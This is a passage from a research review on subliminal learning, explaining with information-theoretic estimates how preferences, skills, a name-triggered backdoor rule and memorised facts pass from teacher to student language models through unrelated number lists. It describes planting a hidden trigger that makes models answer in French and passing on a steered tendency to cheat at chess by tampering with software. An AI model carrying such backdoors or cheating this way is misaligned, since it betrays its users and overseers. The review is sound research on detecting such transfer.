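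Students trained on the same kind of lists with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning showed much less of this. The target phrases became more probable but remained unlikely. Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that the numbers encode the signal well enough, and that the limit on transfer is whether fine-tuning shifts the student far enough to overcome its existing tendencies.

However, the method assumes that the teacher differs from the base model by one fixed vector, added equally across a continuous band of layers. The fit also stalled or failed without 16-bit mixed-precision training. The method did not work at all in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers.

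### Prompted teachers need a different method

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the same contrast in Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a vector at a single layer on 30,000 number lists. The vector gave the model a stronger animal preference than LoRA training did when the lists came from a steered teacher, but no reliable preference when they came from a prompted one. LoRA training on the prompted Llama teacher's lists still produced students that named the target animal almost every time.

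Their explanation is that a prompt changes activations in every layer and which earlier tokens the model attends to, and a single added vector need not reproduce all of that. This seems to conflict with the account by Blank and colleagues, in which one vector carries most of a prompt's effect. The two findings may still be compatible, because Blank and colleagues computed their vector from the model's activations with and without the prompt, whereas Hadley and Gultepe had to find one from the numbers alone. A useful vector could exist without being the one that best predicts the lists. The two groups also worked mostly with different models.

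A prompted teacher's lists contain enough information to work out its prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* for an observer who has the base model and scores the lists under every possible system prompt. Each candidate prompt's expected loss exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence between the teacher and the base model with that prompt. That divergence is zero for the true prompt, so no other prompt can score better, and under mild conditions none can tie. The proof assumes unlimited data, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and no filtering.

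Nobody can try every prompt, so Hu and colleagues search in two stages. They first train a "soft prompt", a block of 128 adjustable vectors that replaces the system prompt's tokens. They then ask the model to write this prompt out in words, one sentence at a time, and keep the sentences that best predict the lists. With 10,000 lists per animal from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. Seven common prompt optimisation methods that don't ask the model for words never produced such a prompt in 20 runs each.

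The prompts recovered by the search reduced the loss about three-quarters as much as the true prompts did. Averaged over four animals, the loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompt and 0.410 with the true one.

The method also worked on datasets that had given ordinary students no preference, recovering prompts that named the trait. Hu and colleagues suspected the training was at fault and tried two changes. They added extra tokens to the student's system prompt, and they trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table of vectors that represent its input tokens. Both changes strengthened transfer and produced it in models that had shown none. So a failed transfer is weak evidence that the data lack the information.

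### From similarity to bits

A similarity of 0.5 may sound modest, but random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close. In *d* dimensions, the share of all directions with a similarity of at least *c* to a given one is roughly (1 − c²) to the power d/2. Taking the logarithm gives the number of bits needed to single out a direction that precisely:

bits ≈ (d/2) × log₂(1/(1 − c²)).

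Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, which gives these values:

| Cosine similarity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 740 |
| 0.67 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 4,300 |

The earlier figure of 750 bits for a similarity of 0.5 includes a small correction that this formula leaves out. Even 4,300 bits, which is about 540 bytes or roughly 700 words of English, is well below the KL limit of 61,000 bits for the cat teacher's lists.

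The formula assumes that the original vector was equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of Morgulis and Hewitt's vectors. By the formula, the similarity of 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" corresponds to about 7,000 bits, but anyone who knew the phrase and the training recipe could produce a similar vector from the base model. The phrase is 24 characters long, or about 24 bits at the usual rate of about one bit per character for English. For such a vector, the formula measures how accurately the student's direction matches the teacher's, but it is a poor measure of how much the student learned that couldn't be worked out from the phrase.

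The random vectors that Blank and colleagues gave to some of their teachers do fit the assumption, so the roughly 750 bits that those lists conveyed were arbitrary information. But each of these teachers wrote 100,000 lists, ten times the standard number, and the students were trained with LoRA. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the similarity exceeded 0.3 for every trait. For a random direction, a similarity of 0.3 would correspond to about 240 bits.

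### Two kinds of label, one first step

None of these experiments explains why recovery stops where it does. A small set of lists may not contain enough information to identify the vector, or the sampling noise in hard labels may limit recovery. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by training students on the same lists with hard labels and with soft labels. Soft labels would not help much if the lists contained too little information.

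Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with vectors for five animals. As in *Subliminal Steering*, the student was a frozen copy of the model with one trainable vector, added in the same layers as the teacher's. They made two comparisons.

The first used only the initial gradient, the direction in which a single training step moves the student's vector. With enough lists, hard and soft labels gave almost the same gradient, so by this measure the sampling noise had averaged out and soft labels offered no advantage. Both gradients were poorly aligned with the teacher's vector.

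In the second comparison, training continued past the first step. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when it trained on soft labels, but with hard labels it recovered much less, even from tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore provide enough coverage, and the noise that seemed to have vanished from the first step must affect later steps.

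This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred texts are nearly enough with soft labels. In their soft-label experiments, the student wrote the texts and the teacher only supplied probabilities, so there was no sampling noise from the teacher to average out.

### What the Fisher matrix measures

Chen and colleagues explain the puzzle with the Fisher matrix, *F*. Imagine nudging the model's internal vector slightly in some direction while it writes a number list. Some nudges change the probabilities of the next tokens a lot, and others hardly change them at all. The Fisher matrix records the size of this effect for every direction. For a small nudge *v*, the KL divergence between the nudged model and the original is about

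½ vᵀFv per token, in natural-log units.

The matrix *F* has perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. The larger λ is, the more a small change in that direction affects the numbers the model writes. A change in a direction with λ near zero barely affects them, but it could still matter a great deal when the model talks about animals, because *F* describes only the effect on number lists.

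If Δ is the teacher's vector, the signal in the first gradient is FΔ rather than Δ. Each component of Δ is multiplied by its own λ, so strongly expressed directions dominate and weak ones nearly disappear. This weighting is why both first gradients pointed the wrong way. More lists give a more accurate estimate of FΔ but don't remove the weighting.

It also fits two earlier measurements. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the cat teacher's numbers have only a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Hadley and Gultepe found a clear correlation of this kind for steered teachers in Gemma, a weaker one in Llama, and no useful signal in the gradients for prompted teachers.

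Hard labels add noise to this signal. Averaged over *N* tokens, the noise has covariance F/N, so its variance along an eigenvector is λ/N. The noise is therefore also smallest in the directions that barely affect the numbers, but its typical size shrinks only in proportion to √λ, while the signal shrinks in proportion to λ.

For example, suppose the teacher's vector has a component of 1 in each of two directions, and the student trains on 10,000 tokens.

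| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Signal in the first gradient (λ × 1) | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Typical noise in the first gradient, √(λ/N) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Estimate after dividing by λ | 1 ± 0.01 | 1 ± 1 |

The first gradient lies almost entirely in the strong direction, where the noise is 1% of the signal, so hard and soft labels seem to agree. To recover the teacher's vector, however, the student has to undo the multiplication by λ, which in the weak direction means multiplying by 10,000. This enlarges the noise as much as the signal, so the error in that direction is as large as the quantity being estimated.

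To test whether *F* causes the distortion, Chen and colleagues estimated it from 30,000 lists from the unsteered model and partly reversed its effect on the first gradient. The corrected gradient aligned much better with the teacher's vector for all five animals. The researchers used the teacher's vector to choose the best correction, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't provide a method that works without that vector.

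### Why further training amplifies the noise

An ordinary training run never divides by λ explicitly, but repeated steps have the same effect. If η is the learning rate, then after *k* steps of plain gradient descent the student has recovered a share

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of the teacher's component in a direction with eigenvalue λ. With η = 0.5, the strong direction in the example is 99.9% complete after ten steps. The weak direction takes about 14,000 steps to get halfway.

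With soft labels, recovering the signal only requires enough training. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen student for 10,000 steps on soft labels from 500 lists. The student recovered strongly expressed directions first, as the formula predicts. By the end, recovery was 99% in the group of directions with the strongest effect on the numbers and 77% in the group with the weakest. The student's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the one the formula predicted.

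With hard labels, each step also builds in some of the noise. The expected squared error in a direction has two parts, where δ is the teacher's component:

(1 − ηλ)²ᵏ δ² + (λ/N) × [(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ)/λ]².

The first part is the signal the student has yet to recover, and it shrinks with every step. The second is the amplified noise, which grows towards 1/(Nλ) and can become very large when λ is small. At some point, further steps add more noise than signal, so stopping there gives the best result.

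More data reduce the noise and so delay that point. In a Qwen experiment with a cat vector, the best stopping point for 500 lists was after 100 updates. As Chen and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of lists, it moved to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates. Training too long made the student worse than one that had learned nothing, which scores 1 on their error scale. The student with 500 lists had reached 2.76 by step 1,000, while the corresponding soft-label student was still improving.

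A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a student has recovered. In the two-direction example, the weak direction is half of the teacher's vector but accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the KL divergence, so a student could miss it entirely with almost no effect on the loss. Similarly, Blank and colleagues trained some LoRA students with plain gradient descent and others with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Even when both groups reached similar losses, only the Adam students acquired the preference for cats.

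Others have made plain gradient descent work by raising the learning rate. Morgulis and Hewitt used 0.3 for Qwen, compared with 0.0002 for Adam, and Tang and colleagues also needed a much higher rate than with Adam. Larger steps would move the model further along the weakly expressed directions, which fits the account, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

### New samples matter more than new prompts

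If noise is the problem, more random draws should help the student about equally whether they come from new prompts or repeated ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by building datasets of equal size in two ways. One kept adding new prompts, each with one list, while the other had the teacher answer a fixed pool of 500 prompts repeatedly. The two worked equally well. Five hundred prompts were already enough for the student, and the additional lists helped by averaging out the teacher's random choices.

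Repeating the same lists does not have this effect. The noise in a dataset is fixed once the teacher has written it, so another pass through the same tokens repeats the same noise. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, saw this in ordinary students with animal preferences. They kept the total number of training examples at 60,000 and varied only how many were distinct. Students trained on more distinct examples acquired more of the trait.

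The same model may explain why some base models are more receptive than others. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B both have 3,584 dimensions, but hard-label recovery was weaker in Gemma. For all five animals, Chen and colleagues found that more of Gemma's vector than Qwen's lay in directions with little effect on the numbers. This comparison covers only two models, so it is suggestive at best.

Their analysis is also local, in that it treats the model's response to a small vector as linear and assumes *F* stays the same throughout training. It also treats tokens as independent, although tokens in the same list are not. It is still unknown whether the same noise limits students of prompted teachers or students trained with LoRA.

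### How much N tokens can reveal

The model also leads to an estimate of how many bits a student could learn. After the student has undone the multiplication by λ, its estimate of each component equals the true value plus noise with variance 1/(Nλ). Suppose that, before seeing any data, the component could be any value from a normal distribution with variance s². The standard formula for a noisy measurement gives ½ log₂(1 + s² ÷ noise variance) bits. Adding up the directions gives

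I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + N·λ·s²).

Each direction has its own λ and s². Quadrupling the number of tokens halves the typical error and adds one bit for a direction that is already well measured, and it can't add more than one bit in any direction. The table illustrates this with a few invented cases.

| λ·s² | 300,000 tokens | 1.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
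| 0.000001 | 0.2 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 0.00000001 | 0.002 bits | 0.009 bits |

Training recovers little about weakly expressed directions until *N* approaches 1/(λ·s²), which would be 100 million tokens in the last row. Before that point, the information grows in proportion to the amount of data, but it starts near zero.

This formula never exceeds the KL limit, because the average KL divergence per token is ½ Σ λ·s² in natural-log units and log(1 + x) is never greater than x. The two limits are nearly equal when every direction is weak, but this formula gives a far lower one when a few strong directions carry the signal. For 300,000 tokens from a teacher with the cat teacher's divergence of 0.20 bits per token, the result depends on how many directions share that divergence equally.

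| Directions sharing the divergence | Information in the tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35 bits |
| 100 | 490 bits |
| 3,584 | 8,300 bits |
| 1 million | 59,000 bits |
| KL limit | 61,000 bits |

An equal division gives the highest total, so these tokens could reveal at most 8,300 bits about a single vector in Qwen, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.98. The fitted vectors in *Subliminal Steering* averaged 0.67. Very unequal directions or imperfect training could explain the lower figure, though those teachers may also have had a different divergence.

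The last two rows matter most for a body of knowledge but are the least certain. A teacher fine-tuned on the watch-repair manual would differ from the base model in up to 7.6 billion weights, not by one vector, so applying the formula to the whole weight update is an extrapolation. *F* could change a lot during such an update, the model's response might be far from linear, and nobody has measured the eigenvalues. The components of a learned update are also unlikely to follow independent normal distributions.

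If the formula does hold roughly, spreading the knowledge over many directions makes each one harder to recover accurately, even when the total number of bits is high. With a million equal directions, the tokens contain nearly everything the KL limit allows, but that is only about 0.06 bits per direction. The noise variance in each component would be twelve times the component's own variance, and the best possible estimate of the update would have a similarity of 0.28 with the real one. Whether a student could recover a single oil setting from such a noisy estimate would depend on how the teacher's weights store it.

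### Theoretical rates for hard and soft labels

A more general result also shows slow progress with sampled tokens. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) studies a student that has to learn a teacher's probabilities from *n* examples, with no assumptions about how either works internally. There are S possible contexts and A possible answers in each. The error is the total variation distance between teacher and student, averaged over contexts. In each context, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any set of answers.

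They compared three kinds of data the student might see: only the sampled answer, the answer with the teacher's probability for it, or the teacher's probabilities for all the answers. The second case arises when a company's interface returns the probability of each generated token, as an early version of OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 did. The last column below gives the number of examples needed for an error of 0.1 with 1,000 contexts and ten possible answers (such as the digits), ignoring constant factors.

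| What the student sees | Worst-case error | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | √(S·A/n) | 1,000,000 |
| Sampled answer and its probability | S·A/n | 100,000 |
| All probabilities | S/n | 10,000 |

To halve its error, the student needs four times as many examples when it trains on sampled answers, and twice as many in the other two cases. The fourfold increase matches the information formula, in which four times as much data adds one bit of precision. With full probabilities, the error doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, because a single example gives the student the probability of every answer in that context. Errors then come only from contexts the student has never seen.

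Partial probabilities help only if the student uses them correctly. Zhao and Zhu proved that weighting the usual penalty for each sampled answer by the teacher's probability leads to the wrong distribution, however much data there is. The student ends up with the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled, so a teacher that divides its answers 60% to 40% produces a student at about 69% to 31%. Penalising the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities avoids this error and achieves the faster rate.

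Training on sampled tokens usually loses less of the signal than in the worst case. When the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability, sampled tokens can work about as well as full probabilities because there is little randomness to average out. Much of the text in a computer program is this predictable. But a token that is nearly certain under both the teacher and the base model reveals little about how they differ.

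These rates apply to a student that learns each context separately. A language model shares what it learns between contexts, which is how Chen's soft-label students could recover a vector from 500 lists without seeing every possible list. It also starts with what it learned in pretraining, which Zhao and Zhu leave out of their analysis. Real students may therefore need far fewer examples than these rates suggest, but learning from sampled tokens can still be a severe handicap. Dubiński and colleagues found a task that a student partly learned from the teacher's top 32 probabilities but did not learn at all from tokens sampled from the teacher.

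## Have skills, conditional rules or memorised facts been passed this way?

A short prompt can also produce most of the traits that experimenters have sent through number lists, such as a love of cats or a pirate's way of speaking, but it could not supply a body of procedures that the student model lacks. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues published tests with more complex targets: an unfamiliar mathematical function, a counting skill, a rule with a hidden trigger, and a readiness to cheat at chess.

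### A function that no model had seen

The function was a small neural network with 420 random parameters. It took four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passed them through two layers of 16 artificial neurons, and returned four whole numbers. Because the parameters were random, a language model's pretraining could not help it predict the output.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of inputs and outputs. They scored it with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The teacher scored 0.92. A linear formula fitted to the same examples scored 0.27, so scoring higher requires reproducing some of the network's non-linear behaviour.

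The teacher then extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The researchers removed any text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. They also recorded the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and deleted any related to the task. A student trained on the probabilities of the remaining tokens scored 0.38 on the random network. Another student, trained with the same settings on the sampled tokens, scored 0.00.

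The sampled tokens did pass on the answer format. Every answer from that student was four whole numbers separated by commas, a format the base model produced in only 3 of 3,000 attempts. Making a 0.1% outcome nearly certain takes about 10 bits. The student may have picked up some of this from the visible format of the training data, since the word lists were also bare and comma-separated.

If 50,000 examples fix each of the function's 420 parameters to about ½ log₂(50,000) = 7.8 bits, the whole function takes roughly 3,300 bits, or about 400 bytes. Each example's answer is four numbers, mostly between −25 and 22, so it holds up to 22 bits, and 50,000 answers hold up to about 1.1 million bits. Even when trained directly on the correct answers, the teacher needed over 300 bits of them for each bit of the function. A teacher with LoRA on all linear layers, instead of only the attention layers,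 needed half as many examples.

The student acquired only a small part of the 3,300 bits. The linear formula has 20 coefficients, which take 100 bits at five bits each, enough for a score of 0.27. A score of 0.38 may therefore need no more than a few hundred bits.

It was also the best of three results. With two other random networks, the students trained on probabilities scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas for those networks. Each student still beat the formula on at least one of the four outputs, so a little non-linear behaviour passed.

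The sampled words may have held some information about the function despite the score of 0.00. Dubiński and colleagues trained both students for 20 passes through the data, which may be too many for hard labels, because Chen and colleagues found that long training can amplify the sampling noise.

### Whole skills from noise in small networks

A much simpler kind of network can learn nearly all of a skill from meaningless data. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the teacher had extra outputs that played no part in its training. The student learned to match the teacher's extra outputs using only images of random noise. In favourable cases, it then recognised real digits about as well as the teacher.

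Cloud and colleagues first showed this with a student that shared all of the teacher's initial weights. Brockers and colleagues found that the student's inner layers could start from different random weights, or even have a different design. But its output weights, which turn its internal vector into a choice of digit, had to resemble the trained teacher's from the start. When the researchers replaced them with random weights, accuracy fell to chance. So the student had to learn how to represent an image, but it started with weights that could turn that representation into a digit.

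Even here, the amount that passed was limited. With a single extra output, accuracy peaked at about 83% however many noise images the student saw. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29% as outputs were added. In a test with between 2 and 47 kinds of characters, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's as the number of kinds grew, which suggests that a manual with thousands of separate settings may transfer poorly. The extra outputs are also exact real numbers, which makes them closer to soft labels than to sampled tokens.

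### Skills and habits that the student already had in part

Sampled tokens did improve a skill the student already had. Dubiński and colleagues gave models a list of 11 to 13 words and asked how often a certain letter occurred in it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was right 27.3% of the time. They trained a teacher on 39,600 labelled examples, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed texts containing words about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the teacher's sampled answers was right 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the base model's answers.

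Transfer was stronger when the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which determine how each token draws on earlier ones. With this change to both models, the teacher scored 95.2% and the student 59.8%. Nemotron-3-Nano, a model from another family, did not acquire the skill and stayed at about 9.5%.

In log-odds, the rise from 27.3% to 59.8% is 2.0 bits, less than a third of the shift for cats in Blank's experiment. This figure measures how much the behaviour changed, not how much information the skill requires. The procedure for counting letters fits in one line of code, but a language model works with tokens, so it also has to know how each token is spelled. Those spellings would take many bits to send. The base model evidently knew many of them already, because a single steering vector of 2,048 numbers raised its accuracy to 48.8%. At 16 bits per number, that vector holds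 about 33,000 bits, far too few to encode the spellings of a whole vocabulary. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from eliciting knowledge the base model already had, not from teaching it to spell.

The chess result is similar. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat in a game it could win only by tampering with the software. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists, along with its top 32 token probabilities at each position, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The base model tried in 10.9%, so the increase is 3.5 bits in log-odds. Control students tried in at most 7.3%. Because the base model already tried to cheat sometimes, the students didn't need to learn how from the numbers.

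### What prompts and steering vectors could not reproduce

If a short prompt could produce these skills, the students would have needed very little information. Dubiński and colleagues tried a range of system prompts, but none matched the students. For letter counting, the best instruction reached 29.8%. For the random network, they described its exact design in the prompt or included as many as 128 worked examples, but every such prompt did worse than always guessing the average output.

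This is expected for the random network. A description of its design leaves out the 420 parameters, which hold almost all the information. The 128 examples hold at most about 2,800 bits, less than the estimated size of the function, and the model would have to work out the parameters from them without any training.

A steering vector was a stronger baseline. The researchers trained one directly on labelled examples of each task and added it at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. For the random network, it did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. The researchers then changed the inputs, first by adding 0.5 to every number and then by writing the numbers as English words.

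| Predictor of the random network | R², whole numbers | R², with 0.5 added | R², numbers in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

In letter counting, the student kept more of its score than the model with the steering vector did when counts were higher than any in the teacher's training data. For counts between 11 and 15, the student answered 11.1% of questions correctly and the steered model answered none correctly.

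Dubiński and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can pass on more than a single steering vector can reproduce, which would limit Blank and colleagues' account. But they trained their vector on the task's correct answers, so it may have overfitted those examples. A vector measured from the student's own activations, as in Blank's experiments, might carry over better to new inputs. The student's change could also amount to several vectors in different layers. Either way, the results show that something more general than a pattern fitted to example answers can pass between models.

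### A short rule that took millions of lists

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The training set had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. The teachers then wrote number lists, which contained neither names nor French.

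Students trained on the teacher's top 32 probabilities over 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no names. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three runs. The students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on, so they had learned a rule about female names rather than a list of them.

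To choose those 90,000 lists, the researchers scored each candidate by how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the base model, then kept the higher-scoring half. Unfiltered lists would have contained less information per token to distinguish the teacher from the base model.

The rule also passed through sampled tokens, but only with 4.5 million lists. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the end. The dataset had over 200 million tokens, at about 50 tokens per list.

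The rule fits in one sentence: "If the prompt includes a female name, always answer in French." At 0.84 to 2.07 bits per character, that is about 50 to 130 bits, half as many as in the prompt that made a teacher love cats. Yet this student trained on 450 times as many lists as the standard animal experiment uses, so the length of a behaviour's description doesn't predict how much data a student will need to acquire the behaviour.

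A likely reason is that the rule has almost no effect on a list of numbers. The French teacher's rule applied only when the prompt contained a name, whereas the cat teacher's prompt told it to show its love in every answer. In Chen's analysis, the French rule would lie in directions with small eigenvalues, which students recover slowly from sampled tokens. No one has measured those eigenvalues for this teacher, so this explanation is a guess.

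The French rate also understates what the students learned. Dubiński and colleagues took each model's most probable answer, so French appeared only when it was more probable than English. They therefore also measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, raised the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. By this measure, the students trained on probabilities showed 28% of the teachers' effect on average. Some other runs with sampled tokens showed a small effect but produced no French.

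Dividing 4.5 million by 90,000 is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of training data, because the experiments differed in other ways. The sampled-token experiment had only one student and used a different teacher, a base model with a steering vector. It also trained a smaller LoRA adapter on more of the student's layers. That choice matters because, in the experiments with probabilities, rank-8 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward layers never brought the French rate above 1.0%.

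The steering-vector teacher shows that a vector can produce a conditional rule even when it is the same for every prompt. Its effect on the answer depended on whether the prompt contained a female name. This was possible because the base model could already recognise female names and write French, so the vector needed only to link the two.

### The topic can pass without the attitude

Some students fail to learn even one bit about how two familiar ideas go together, such as whether their teacher loves or hates an animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told some teachers to love an animal or a colour and others to hate it. They trained each student on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers. Naming the animal would take far more than one bit.

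When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third named one in 60% of answers. These students had mostly learned that cats were important.

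The attitude did pass for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. Amjith and colleagues conclude that the transfer of attitude depends on the trait. If a watch-repair manual failed to pass in a similar way, a student would be more likely to mention springs but would know no better whether to release one before or after removing the wheel beside it.

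### Recovering facts that the student never saw

Memorised facts have passed between models, though under very different conditions. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová gave teachers random items with random labels, which a model can only memorise. They trained each student on the teacher's soft labels (its probabilities for each possible label) for some of the items, then tested it on the rest. The labels are independent, so the correct labels for the first group don't help a student predict those for the second, and any success must come from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities.

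The simplest case shows how this can work. Suppose each item is a list of *d* random numbers, x₁ to x_d, and has the label "yes" or "no". The teacher computes a score

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. A hard label reveals only whether z is positive, but a soft label reveals z itself. For each item it sees, the student then has one equation with *d* unknown weights. Once it has *d* independent equations, it can solve for every weight and reproduce the teacher's answer to any item.

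If there are *n* items and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, soft labels determine the teacher when

ρn ≥ d, or n ≥ d/ρ.

A teacher of this kind can memorise at most about 2d random labels. So when the number of items is between d/ρ and 2d, the teacher has memorised every label and the student can recover them all. This range exists only if the student sees more than half of the items.

With d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 2,000 items. The student sees 1,600 of them and can work out the labels of the other 400. In the experiment, its accuracy on the withheld items reached 99% at almost exactly this point. Those 400 labels contain 400 bits of information. The 1,600 scores the student used to work them out would take 51,200 bits to store at 32 bits each, so the channel had over 100 times the capacity it needed.

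Below the threshold, students still did better than chance on the withheld items, because an incomplete set of equations narrows down the weights. In networks with a hidden layer, Behrens and Zdeborová found that a student could either memorise the soft labels it had seen, which gave some accuracy on the withheld items, or match the teacher's whole function. With enough data, some students switched from memorising the labels to matching the function during training, and their accuracy jumped to 100%.

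### Label temperature

Soft labels depend on a temperature setting, τ. The teacher gives each possible answer a raw score, and the label divides every score by τ before turning the scores into probabilities. For three answers with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Label temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
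| 10 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

In exact arithmetic, any of these labels would reveal the differences between the scores. But at a temperature of 0.1, the second answer's probability is about two in a billion, which is too small to affect training much, so the label is practically a hard label. A very high temperature also hides the differences, because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal.

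Behrens and Zdeborová tested the effect on small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers after they had memorised most of their 3,830 training sums but before they had learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers recovered sums from the teacher's training set that had been withheld from them, in some cases all of them. They did no better than their teachers on sums that the teachers had never seen. At a temperature of 0.1, students' results did not depend on which teacher they had, and with enough examples they could learn the general rule that their teachers had not learned.

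Small probabilities matter for this kind of transfer. In a network with 100 possible answers, setting even the lowest probability to zero reduced a student's accuracy on withheld items. Removing one answer from the soft labels of all other items destroyed the student's accuracy on items with that answer. A student that never saw items with that answer still did well on them if the labels of other items kept the answer's probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore suspect that the common practice of keeping only the most likely answers would block the recovery of memorised items. But Dubiński's students learned part of the random network from 32 probabilities, so shortened labels don't block every kind of transfer.

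### Thousands of bits in GPT-2

Of these experiments, one using GPT-2 comes closest to testing factual knowledge in a language model. Behrens and Zdeborová randomly assigned each of 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to one of 1,000 classes, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher to memorise the pairs, then trained students on soft labels for some of them, at a temperature of 20.

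Each class is worth log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits. With 80% of the items seen, the student got 65.2% of the other 1,200 right, or about 782 items, which gives

782 × 9.97 ≈ 7,800 bits.

This slightly overstates the result, because we can't tell from the student's answers which ones are correct. The formula used earlier for multiple-choice tests accounts for that uncertainty and gives about 6,700 bits with 1,000 options.

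| Items seen | Items withheld | Accuracy on withheld items | Bits in the correct answers | Bits after allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 21.3% | 10,200 | 6,600 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 52.4% | 15,700 | 12,700 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 65.2% | 7,800 | 6,700 |

A student can learn thousands of bits of arbitrary information that isn't explicit in its training examples. At one bit per character, 7,800 bits is about 1,300 words of English. That is far more information than the French rule contains, and more than the estimated size of the whole random network.

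But the conditions were much more favourable than in the number-list experiments. The student trained on items from the task it was tested on, with the same format and the same 1,000 possible answers. For each item, it also received the teacher's probability for every answer. For 4,800 items, that is 4.8 million probabilities, or 77 million bits at 16 bits each. The student recovered about one bit for every 10,000 it received. The experiment does not show that the same facts could pass through unrelated text, or through a single sampled answer per item.

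### Text that the teacher had memorised

A student model may not learn most of the passages its teacher memorised, even when it trains on the relevant text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. For comparison, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model directly on the same texts.

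The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the smaller model had not. A student of the smaller size, trained on the same texts with the teacher's probabilities, memorised only 18 of these. Another student, trained on text the teacher wrote when given the first 50 tokens of each example, memorised 50 of the 1,955, or about 2.6%. The teacher reproduced the passages it had memorised, so this student's training data contained their exact words.

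The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students, because a model of their size, by definition, failed to memorise these passages from the original text. Reproducing 50 tokens exactly is also a stricter test than remembering a fact. Still, the result shows that a student can train on a passage several times without being able to repeat it.

Borkar and colleagues also found that a higher label temperature reduced memorisation, the opposite of its effect in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments. The difference probably comes from what each group tested. Borkar's students had to reproduce text from their own training set, and the flatter labels produced by a higher temperature make a student less certain of the exact next word. Behrens and Zdeborová tested students on items they had never seen. The useful information about those items was in the small probabilities, which flatter labels make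 easier to learn.

### No direct test with sampled numbers or code

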